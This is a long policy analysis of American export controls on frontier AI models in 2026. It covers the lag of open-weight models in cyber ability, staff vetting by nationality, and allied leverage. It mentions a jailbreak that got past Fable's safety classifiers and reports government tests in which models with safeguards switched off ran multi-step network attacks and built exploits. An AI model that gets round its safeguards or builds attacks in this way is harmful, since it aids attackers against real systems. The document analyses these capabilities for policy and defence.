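In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models found the same flaws as Fable. Kimi K2.7 is the most important of these to the argument for denying access, because it is an open-weight Chinese model. A foreign attacker could have downloaded it and found those particular flaws without Fable.

Anthropic's announcement does not mention anyone outside the company repeating the comparison, and it does not explain how the company set the task. A weak model can spot a flaw more easily in a short piece of code that someone has already picked out than in a whole program, so the result depends partly on how much code each model had to search.

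The company also argues that the jailbreak did not produce the answers its safeguards are meant to block. Its classifiers stop clearly harmful requests, such as a request for a chain of attack programs. As a safety margin, they also stop ambiguous requests and some that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable than for any earlier model, so Fable refuses more honest programmers. The company believes that every jailbreak reported by the end of June reached only requests within the margin or slightly beyond it.

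These tests measured what one jailbreak unlocked in Fable, so they do not show that Mythos's abilities are ordinary. A weaker model that finds the flaws on Amazon's list may still miss many others that Mythos would find. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model at the time and than all but the most skilled human experts.

Independent evidence supports much of that description. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that an attacker has to find a weakness and then build an exploit, a program or input that takes advantage of it. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build exploits, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in that ability.

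A joint test by the British and American governments in July showed the size of the gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how models performed on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The strongest models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3, which is newer than Kimi K2.7, did so in none. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the results measure what an attacker could do with an unprotected copy rather than with an ordinary account.

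If Anthropic described Amazon's jailbreak accurately, its comparison is therefore a good argument that the jailbreak did not justify shutting down Fable. The comparison does little to support putting an unrestricted Mythos on general sale in June.

### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers usually measure an open-weight model's lag by finding the first closed model that reached its score and counting the time between the two releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general ability and put Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights and 93 days on 3 December. It will grow by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

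Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) put the lag at six to seven months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July, based on tests of an earlier model, GLM-5.2. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

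AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a Claude model released four months before it. AISI also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI places more weight on the short tasks because it has many more of them than simulated networks.

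Several things explain why the published figures differ:

- **The ability measured.** Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used Epoch AI's general index. Since the same organisation found a lag of six to seven months on its cyber index, much of the difference probably comes from the subject. An open-weight model can catch up in writing ordinary software while it is still behind in building attacks.
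- **Public and private tests.** *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a test whose questions they have seen, so public scores may flatter it.
- **Which closed models count.** Raschka includes only models that the public could use. A laboratory may have reached the same score earlier with a private model, and a government that wants to withhold Mythos is interested in exactly such models.
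- **The date.** Lee and Barry published their estimate in October, before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. One good release can shorten the lag by months.

The trend is also uncertain. AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed since 2025, but the general lag reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

AISI's newest results, published on 8 December, suggest that the cyber lag has broadly stayed the same since July. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the same network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither broke into the hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra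 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had done so. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, but enough to show that Kimi is no longer far behind Mythos 5 at this kind of task.

No human defenders were watching these simulated networks, and AISI warns that the results do not necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended one. Still, each successful attack by Kimi cost only about $42. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to reach the current closed frontier in 2027. If the gap stays within AISI's range of four to seven months, they would reach it between April and July.

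### What a short delay is worth

How much an adversary loses by waiting depends on how fast the best models improve. One measure of this is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR, which developed the measure, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the leading horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/110) during a delay of *d* days.

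The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks. The table shows the figure for someone using a model that lags behind them by various lengths of time.

| Delay | Growth in the leading horizon | Horizon of the older model |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days, the length of the June controls | 1.1 times | 24 hours |
| 30 days, the longest voluntary review | 1.2 times | 22 hours |
| 93 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on 3 December | 1.8 times | 15 hours |
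| Six months | 3.2 times | 8.5 hours |

On these figures, an attacker 18 days behind has a tool almost as good as the newest one. A six-month lag is a much bigger handicap, because the older model usually can't complete tasks that take a person two or three working days.

A defender may get more from the same 18 days than the small change in the horizon suggests. A well-staffed team that already knows of a flaw in its own software can often write, test and install a fix in that time. Thirty days allows one round of the monthly updates that many software companies issue. In six months an organisation can go through several rounds and replace some old equipment, though equipment whose software nobody maintains may still be no safer.

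Time horizon is only a rough measure of cyber ability. METR's tasks mostly involve ordinary software work, and the measure is based on a 50% success rate. A criminal who can try a thousand targets may be satisfied with a 1% success rate, while a spy who must not set off an alarm needs far more than 50%. Time horizon also does not show whether a model has a particular skill, such as taking full control of a browser, that turns a minor fault into a serious attack.

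AISI measures a separate time horizon for cyber tasks, based on 80% reliability. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that AISI estimated this horizon's doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Mythos and GPT-5.5 then improved faster still. If the leading cyber horizon doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow about 2.4-fold in six months, compared with 3.2-fold using METR's doubling time. Over 18 days, growth would be about 1.1-fold using either doubling time.

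These are averages, and progress comes with new releases rather than day by day. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in April 2026, when it tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An 18-day delay right after such a jump could keep an important new ability from attackers, but would achieve almost nothing halfway between two releases. This supports the administration's choice to focus on the weeks around a launch, though it does not show that barring every foreigner was necessary.

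### What attackers used in autumn 2026

The NCSC reported on 24 November that it had seen a "marked rise" in attacks by people using AI since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they were not new. The NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

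Price helps explain why attackers would choose open models. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run against a simulated network in AISI's July tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network, but an attacker could buy about 70 runs with it for the price of one with Claude. By using an open model, the attacker also avoids a developer that monitors requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI set it.

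Large open-weight models still need powerful chips, which an attacker has to buy, rent or steal. This obstacle is temporary. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

If the NCSC is right about the tools, limits on allied governments do little to stop such attacks. Criminals can still use GLM-5.2 when AISI or a British hospital is barred from Mythos, while the people under attack lose a better tool for defence. With general sale, it is more reasonable to worry about resold access, because every additional customer is another account that someone could steal or rent out. Developers can reduce that risk by verifying customers' identities and limiting bulk use. A vetted government laboratory with a few named users is among the least likely sources of resold accounts.

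Some commentators concluded in June that it was too late to withhold Mythos. Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, argued that advances in open-weight models had made the debate "moot". That week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 one day after the American order, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

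Uren's advice to prepare was sound, but the tests do not support the claim that there was nothing left to withhold. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3, which was stronger than GLM-5.2, still could not take full control of Chrome in July. On average, it reached step 17 of AISI's 32-step attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Mythos 5 gave its users an advantage that summer, and no open-weight model matched it until the autumn.

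### Repairs during a restricted release

Supporters of denial can also cite the NCSC's findings. Attackers may have relied on cheap open models because they couldn't get the best closed ones. If everyone had been able to use Mythos 5 without safeguards in June, criminals could have had five extra months with a model that good. State hackers also take more trouble to hide their tools, so they may be using better ones than the NCSC saw.

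Supporters of withholding can argue that it is enough for defenders to find and repair the worst flaws before attackers get an equivalent model, even if the ability doesn't stay secret. Installed repairs are permanent, so an attacker who downloads a Mythos-level model in November will find fewer openings than one who had it in June. AISI similarly describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems. On this argument, even a few weeks' delay could be worthwhile if the developers of widely used software spent it on repairs.

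There is little public evidence of how many flaws Anthropic's partners repaired. The company's announcement at the end of the June controls gives no count. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the delay was long enough, or whether much of it passed without any repairs.

Z.ai has published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that it identified in 269 open-source software projects, including parts of the Linux operating system, according to eWeek. The total is for flaws found, not flaws repaired, and volunteers with little spare time maintain many such projects. If AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them, finding more of them does not make anyone safer. The ledger also shows that defenders can find some flaws with an open-weight model, without waiting for Mythos.

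Even a prompt repair can briefly increase the danger, because developers of open-source software often publish a repair before their users receive it in an update. An attacker can study the repair to find the flaw, then attack everyone who has not yet updated. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Restricting the best American model does not close this gap between publication and installation. Closing it requires developers to deliver updates sooner and users to install them quickly.

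Allies benefit from some repairs even if they cannot use the model. When an American company repairs a flaw in an operating system, the update also protects British hospitals that run it. But American testers are unlikely to search the software that Britain's tax authority wrote for itself, and they may not have permission to see it. British defenders have to find the flaws in that software themselves, and during a ban on foreign users they have to use a weaker model.

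## Can AI companies divide access by nationality among their staff?

The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as its foreign customers, from Fable and Mythos. Anthropic cut off every customer because it couldn't tell which ones were foreign. It knows much more about its staff. Every new employee in the United States fills in a form, the I-9, stating whether they are a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work. An American company could use these forms to list most of the foreign persons on its staff within a day. It would need to check further only for people such as refugees, who tick the same box as holders of work visas but are not foreign persons under the export rules.

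Companies can easily remove foreign employees' access, but many of those employees build the models. Some also work abroad, since Anthropic has an office in Singapore and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The June order applied to every location outside the United States, so a similar order about Gemini would bar everyone at the London laboratory, including any Americans, from using a model the laboratory helped to build.

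### Reactions inside the laboratories

NDTV, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the order caused panic at Anthropic and that internal discussions were full of questions about the threat. Nearly a week later, many employees still didn't know why the government had acted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted foreign staff at Anthropic and the other cleared organisations, so the legal bar on their use of Mythos 5 lasted 14 days. Officials had evidently decided by then that foreigners working for a trusted organisation were an acceptable risk.

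Anthropic's competitors worried that they would be next. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that weekend that the company had argued forcefully to the government in favour of hiring the best people from anywhere. The Information reported his message in *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, which The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) summarises.

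Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report by The Information that administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order of 2 June. Ten days later, Lutnick's letter imposed the same restriction on one company. This may not have been deliberate, since a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world covers foreign employees whether or not officials were thinking of them.

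On the night of the order, Albergotti (2026) warned in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that such a rule could make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, because so many foreigners work on them. That overstates the effect of the June letter, which named two finished models and allowed Anthropic to apply for licences. The warning would be more accurate if the government applied the same requirement to models still in training.

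Customers with foreign staff had a similar problem. Some software switches to a developer's newest model automatically, as Greenberg Traurig pointed out, so a company might not have known that its foreign programmers were using Fable.

### How many researchers are foreign

The most widely quoted figure is more than three years old. Just Security reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That figure includes naturalised citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied abroad, none of whom export law treats as foreign persons.

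Just Security also cites the Global AI Talent Tracker of MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy. Of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, 38% had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. The tracker found that 72% of China-educated AI researchers worked at American institutions. These figures record where people studied, not their citizenship, and many of the researchers work at universities. Frontier laboratories publish only part of their research, so the backgrounds of their staff may be quite different from those of the researchers counted here.

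Company-level data is scarce. The US government approved H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, for 219 Anthropic employees or recruits between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). Some of those people may since have left or become permanent residents. The count also omits staff abroad and foreigners on other visas, so it can't show what share of Anthropic's staff the June order covered.

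Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. The filing does not give the number of staff who depend on visas, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026).

### Four employees under the export rules

A foreign employee's access depends mainly on whether BIS has imposed a special licence requirement, as it did in June. Otherwise, a company needs a licence only to release technology or source code that the regulations control for that employee's country. BIS has removed its 2025 classification for model weights, so no rule now applies specifically to them. Some of a model's answers may still contain controlled information, and those about weapons may fall under the State Department's stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

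The table compares four engineers at an American laboratory. The two on work visas have no permanent residence.

| Employee | Worldwide licence requirement, as in June | Ordinary rules |
|---|---|---|
| British citizen in London | Cannot use the named models without a licence | Can use the models and probably work on the weights; may need a licence for some controlled technology |
| British citizen in San Francisco on a work visa | Cannot use the named models without a licence | Much the same as in London |
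| Chinese citizen in San Francisco on a work visa | Cannot use the named models without a licence | Can use the models for most work; needs a licence for much more controlled technology |
| Canadian in San Francisco with US permanent residence | Full access | Full access |

If the laboratory shares controlled source code with the two British engineers, it makes an ordinary export to the one in London and a deemed export to the one in San Francisco. Exceptions cover both, letting companies release certain controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence.

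Just Security points out that Chinese citizens have no comparable exception. A Chinese engineer can still use a model to write and check ordinary software, because BIS's guidance does not treat use of a hosted program as an export. But his laboratory needs a licence before it shows him technology that the regulations control for China. Under ITAR, the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, so the laboratory would have to keep him out of tests designed to produce weapons information.

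The Canadian is not a foreign person, so neither set of rules restricts her in San Francisco. But under a requirement like the one in June, she would lose access if she spent a month working from Toronto, because the restriction also depended on location.

A Chinese citizen with US permanent residence has the same rights as a Canadian with the same status. He could lawfully have used Mythos 5 in San Francisco throughout the June ban, but a Briton on a work visa could not. If officials feared Chinese intelligence, the ban was a poor way to separate risky employees from safe ones.

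US export rules differ in how they treat people who have changed nationality. BIS looks at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it treats someone who was born in China and later became British as British. ITAR counts every citizenship the person has held, so the State Department would also treat them as Chinese. A laboratory might be able to let them read its source code but have to exclude them from a weapons test.

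### How a technology control plan works

Aerospace firms, chipmakers and universities have dealt with these rules for decades. They use technology control plans, written procedures for deciding which employees may see controlled technology and under what conditions. In its guidance, BIS expects these plans to include management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security argues that AI laboratories should adapt these plans instead of barring foreigners from their models.

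A laboratory would start by listing what it needs to protect, including model weights, source code, unreleased models and the results of tests on dangerous subjects. It would then work out how much harm someone could do with each item and which jobs require it. An engineer of any nationality who improves Claude's billing system doesn't need the weights.

The laboratory would next screen employees according to their access, and would most thoroughly check the few who could do the most damage. The screening levels below follow Just Security's proposal.

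| Access | Screening |
|---|---|
| Most jobs | Check immigration status, and check the name against government lists of restricted people and organisations |
| Querying unreleased models, or testing models on cyberattacks or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Review contacts with foreign governments and businesses, travel and financial ties |
| Moving raw weights or switching off safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, review based on the government's rules for security clearances, and further checks throughout the job |

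The review in the middle row borrows from a section of ITAR for foreign companies that hold American defence data. That section does not bar employees from the data because of nationality alone. The company can instead screen them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business ties. For the most sensitive jobs, a laboratory could borrow from the guidelines for American security clearances, which cover foreign influence, loyalty to another country and money problems. Such a review might clear a Chinese citizen with no ties to the state and could reject an American with large debts to a foreign businessman.

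The laboratory also has to enforce the grades. It can limit which accounts can reach the weights and require a second person to approve any copy. Just Security recommends logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. The logs would deter misuse, help investigators find out what someone had seen, and give the company a record to show BIS if it had to report a violation.

Companies can apply for licences in the remaining cases. Each application covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, which officials examine for signs that the person might pass technology to someone else. BIS can require the company to follow its control plan as a condition of approval. While the application is pending, the company has to keep the employee away from the controlled work. A company can tolerate this for a few specialists, but not for half a research team that needs the model every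 day.

### How an AI laboratory differs from an aerospace firm

An aerospace firm knows which files contain a missile's drawings, so it can lock them in a folder and record who opens it. But a model can produce new information whenever someone asks. An employee might type an innocent question about rocket fuel and get an answer that the State Department would consider weapons data. Such answers are more likely from internal models, which tend to be more capable and have fewer safeguards than the public versions.

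The laboratory therefore can't fully sort its secrets in advance. It often won't know whether an answer falls under BIS's rules, ITAR or neither until a specialist has read it. Nobody can read every answer that thousands of employees receive, so software would have to flag the worrying ones, and it would miss some. The logs would also hold dangerous answers in one place, so they would need strict protection.

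An aerospace firm can usually divide the work as well, so that a foreigner can design cabin seats without seeing the engine. In an AI laboratory, staff on different projects would all be using the same model, which may also write their code. If an American engineer asks a restricted model to repair a program and a British colleague reviews the result, the colleague has used the model's work without logging in. BIS's older guidance suggests that this is allowed unless the program itself contains controlled technology. Under an order as broad as Lutnick's, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to stop such reviews.

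These difficulties are much greater when the government controls a whole model than when it controls particular information. A laboratory can exclude foreign staff from a test on nerve agents without disrupting much else, but it can hardly keep them from using a model that everyone relies on for ordinary programming.

AI companies already divide access among their staff by criteria other than nationality. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI screens off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. At Meta, staff from other departments can't enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit.

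### Employment and privacy law

US discrimination law limits how a company can use nationality. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers from favoring citizens over permanent residents or refugees in hiring and firing, unless another law or a government contract requires it. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export-compliance checks discriminated against permanent residents by requiring them to show foreign passports. An AI company that demanded extra documents from permanent residents could make the same mistake.

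People on temporary visas have less protection against citizenship discrimination, so a company can keep a British visa holder from a model when export law requires it. But the Civil Rights Act protects all employees against discrimination by national origin. A company would probably break that law if it barred an American citizen from a project because she was born in Beijing. Reviews of employees' foreign contacts can also affect people from one country much more than others, and the company would then have to show that the job justified the reviews.

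Background checks raise another problem in California, where most of the leading laboratories have their headquarters. When an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character or way of life, the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to explain the nature and scope of the inquiry and get written permission. The person can also ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A report that mentioned a suspected foreign agent among an applicant's friends could reveal whom the investigators were watching.

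Just Security suggests that Congress override the state's rules for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. Honest applicants would then lose a safeguard, because they can't correct a mistake in a report they never see. A federal employee who loses a security clearance generally gets a written explanation, as far as national security allows, and can appeal. A laboratory that adopts the government's screening standards could also adopt its appeals process.

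In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race. If a licence let Anthropic's London office share a model with British staff but not with a Chinese colleague, the colleague might be able to claim discrimination. The Act makes an exception for proportionate steps to safeguard national security, but the company would have to persuade a tribunal that following an American export rule met that test. An order that barred the whole London office would be less of a problem under the Act, because it would treat all the staff alike.

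The State Department adopted the ITAR section on substantive contacts in 2011, partly because allied companies had trouble obeying American nationality rules while complying with their own countries' discrimination and privacy laws. An AI laboratory in London could likewise screen staff for contacts with restricted countries instead of by nationality.

EU law generally forbids employers to discriminate between workers from different member states, and several countries have broader laws. A company's Dublin office would have difficulty giving French engineers access to a model while refusing it to Romanians. EU data protection rules also require a company to have a lawful reason for collecting details of an employee's family and finances, and to collect only what it needs. Britain has similar rules. These rules would also apply to prompt logs and to any vetting file the company sent to the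 American government.

### What National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 offers

A week before the June order, President Trump signed a memorandum that took a different approach to foreign staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, by 3 October, to protect the most advanced AI. The agencies could help by sharing intelligence about threats, joining companies in attacking their own models to find weaknesses, improving data centre security, and "assisting with personnel vetting".

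A government agency can check things a company can't. For example, it may know that an applicant's supposed employer is a front for a foreign spy agency. The agency could keep the evidence and send the laboratory only a recommendation on access. According to Just Security, this would reduce friction with California's rules, but the laboratory would have to trust a judgment it couldn't examine.

The offer is also quite limited. Under the memorandum, the partnerships "may" include vetting, all the work is subject to available funds, and companies have no right to help. The deemed-export rules do not change, so a foreign employee who passes a government check may still need a licence. The scheme is also voluntary for companies, whereas Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the laboratories' security as its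 own responsibility rather than a private business decision.

Anthropic has a particular reason to hesitate. According to Rahman, the company warns in its share filing that its public positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". EconoTimes found no completed action of this kind in the filing. But a foreign engineer might not want to give details of her family and travel to a government that controls her visa and has been in court with her employer. The vetting agencies could reduce this fear by promising not to pass their files to immigration officials unless they find evidence of a crime.

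### Insider theft and foreign pressure

Insiders do pose a danger to AI companies. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. According to the indictment, he joined Google in 2019 and began uploading its files to a personal account in May 2022. Within weeks, a Chinese company had offered him the job of chief technology officer. He copied the material into a note-taking program and saved it as PDF files before uploading it. While he was in China, another employee scanned his badge at an American office to make it look as if he was at work.

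A check when Google hired Ding would probably have found nothing, since the Chinese job offer came about three years later. A nationality rule would have kept him from the files only if he lacked permanent residence. Further checks during his employment would have been more likely to find something, because he travelled to China and had business ties there. Strict limits on copying might have stopped him regardless of his motives.

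American citizens can also work for foreign states. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, an American who had worked at Twitter, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had taken payments from a Saudi official and looked up private data about critics of the Saudi government. A rule based on nationality would not have restricted his access, but a review of his finances might have revealed the payments.

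Some spies seek jobs at the companies they target. Anthropic says in its filing that people using false identities have sought jobs there and that it expects more to try, as Constantin reports. American prosecutors have brought several cases over North Koreans who got remote technology jobs at American companies by posing as Americans. A nationality rule works badly against someone whose forged papers show the right nationality, so the employer has to verify applicants' identities, perhaps by meeting them in person.

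On 9 October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached its model weights. If the charge is true, controls on access to models would not have stopped the engineer, because recording conversations about the models doesn't require access to them.

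Foreign states may also put pressure on honest employees. Anthropic warns in its filing that state-backed groups and competitors could do this after people join the company. According to Constantin's article, a Russian has been charged with stalking staff at Palantir, an American data company with many government customers. An engineer with parents in China is more exposed to threats against family than a colleague with parents in Ohio. This is the best argument for paying some attention to nationality, or at least to family ties. It is also a reason to give such employees someone to call if they are threatened, since they may hide the threat if they expect to lose their jobs.

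### The cost in talent

A company that takes these precautions too far will lose people it needs. Anthropic told investors that talent was among its most important advantages and that immigration restrictions could make it harder to hire and keep qualified staff, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*. Companies list almost every possible risk in share filings, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic has lost anyone. In 2023, though, the company told the government that it had trouble finding AI experts because of a domestic shortage and the limits of the H-1B system.

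Visa fees matter less to a company of Anthropic's size than limits on which staff can use its models, because a researcher without access to the best one is of little use to it. The administration introduced a $100,000 fee for some H-1B petitions in September 2025, though court orders have blocked its collection. Paying it for all 219 people would have cost Anthropic about $22 million, compared with revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026.

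The employees face a greater risk. Rahman reports that the administration has proposed ending the 60-day grace period that lets foreign workers stay in the country after losing a job. Without it, an engineer who lost her job because an export order had made her work impossible could have to leave at once. A researcher choosing between offers from San Francisco and London would have good reason to consider this.

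China would like to hire some of these people. Just Security notes that Beijing recruits through programmes such as Qiming and has approached leading researchers with no ties to China. If a Chinese researcher leaves Anthropic because of a nationality rule and joins DeepSeek, the rule might help DeepSeek more than a few stolen documents would. There is no public count of people who left after the June order, and the order was too brief to give them much time to leave.

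Graded vetting deals with both concerns better than a ban by nationality. It puts the closest checks on the few people who can copy a model, and it can catch an American paid by a foreign state. Most foreign researchers would notice little change in their work. Vetting still burdens Chinese staff most, because a review of contacts will flag anyone who regularly calls relatives in China, and because the licensing rules are strictest for Chinese staff. A laboratory can reduce the unfairness by judging what a contact involves rather than counting calls, and by offering anyone who fails the review for one job another job of similar standing.

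The June order required a licence for every foreign employee at Anthropic, however carefully the company had vetted them. In any future order, BIS could exempt staff covered by an approved control plan.

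## Does restricting allies strengthen American influence?

When the US government cuts an ally off from a model, the ally may make concessions to avoid being cut off again. The cutoff also gives the ally a reason to find another supplier. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described both effects in 2019, using bank transfers and the internet as examples.

### Hubs and the states that control them

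Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, describe a network as a set of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. As a network grows, newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, so a few nodes become hubs that almost everyone uses. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

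Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international transfers. SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia, which Newman says in Krugman's *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (2026) made the data "easy pickings" for the US government after the attacks of September 2001. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after the EU adopted sanctions under American pressure.

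To use a hub against other countries, a government needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's owner obey. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought the United States could watch foreigners through its internet companies but had no institution that could order those companies to cut other countries off. The June order tried to use export law to cut them off. It is legally uncertain whether using a hosted model counts as an export, so it is also uncertain whether the United States now has such an institution.

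The theory also holds that states that have lost access to a network, or fear losing it, may isolate themselves from it, retaliate through hubs of their own, or build ways around the existing hub. When the United States decided to exclude the Chinese company ZTE from its supply chains, the Chinese government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman thought allies' reactions would matter more than adversaries'. European allies rely more heavily on these networks than China or Russia does. But they also control some important nodes, could more credibly set up alternatives, and stay only while leaving would harm them more than staying.

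### How well the theory fits hosted models

Hosted models allow the panopticon effect because every request passes through computers that belong to the developer or a cloud company. Under the PRISM surveillance programme, the US government could legally compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners. If it made a similar demand of Anthropic, which keeps customer data for 30 days, it could learn which weaknesses a European agency had been looking for in its own networks. There is no public evidence that it has made such a demand.

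The chokepoint effect is weaker than in banking, at least for individual customers. A bank can't easily leave SWIFT on its own because other banks use it, whereas a hospital can replace Claude without other hospitals doing the same. However, switching to GPT or Gemini would still leave the hospital under the US government's power. To escape that, it would have to run an open-weight model on its own computers or buy from a non-American company such as Mistral.

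Farrell and Newman note that oil is hard to use as this kind of weapon because the market has many suppliers and no single point of control. Open-weight models have made the market for AI that does ordinary office and programming work more like the oil market. The best models for finding software flaws are still more like SWIFT, since a few American companies control them. The United States therefore gets the most leverage from the restricted models and the least from the everyday services that most foreign customers buy.

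### What each side could withhold

The table gives rough estimates of how quickly each government could use its main assets in a dispute over access, and what it would lose by doing so.

| Asset | Main holders | Speed | Cost to the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted models | United States | Hours | Lost sales and trust for American developers |
| Cloud services | United States | Hours or days | Much larger lost sales, and disruption to American firms abroad |
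| Chip designs | United States | Days to stop new sales, but installed chips keep working | Lost sales, and more demand for rival designs |
| Chip-making equipment | Netherlands, Japan | Days to refuse a machine, months to affect chip supply | Lost sales and probable American retaliation |
| Chip production | Taiwan, South Korea | Days to stop shipments, weeks or months to affect data centres | Severe damage to a main export industry and to relations with a military protector |
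| Sites and energy | Many states | Months or years, mainly by refusing new data centres | Lost investment and less computing power at home |
| Testing expertise | Britain above all | Immediately | Less early knowledge of new models |
| Researchers | Britain, Canada, France and others | Years | High salaries, with no power to make people return |
| Markets | European Union above all | Months or years | Lost access for its own users if it blocks a sale |

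Withholding American models and cloud services would do serious damage faster than withholding any other asset. Britain could withhold its testing expertise immediately, but that would do less damage. Most of the other assets that could do serious damage would take months to have an effect, or would hurt the country withholding them at least as much as they would hurt the United States.

Chip-making equipment looks like the allies' strongest asset, because only the Dutch company ASML can make the machines that print the most advanced chips. But a Dutch government would struggle to use this as leverage against the United States. Taiwanese factories make most of the advanced AI chips that American companies design, so a refusal to supply or service the machines would hurt Taiwan first.

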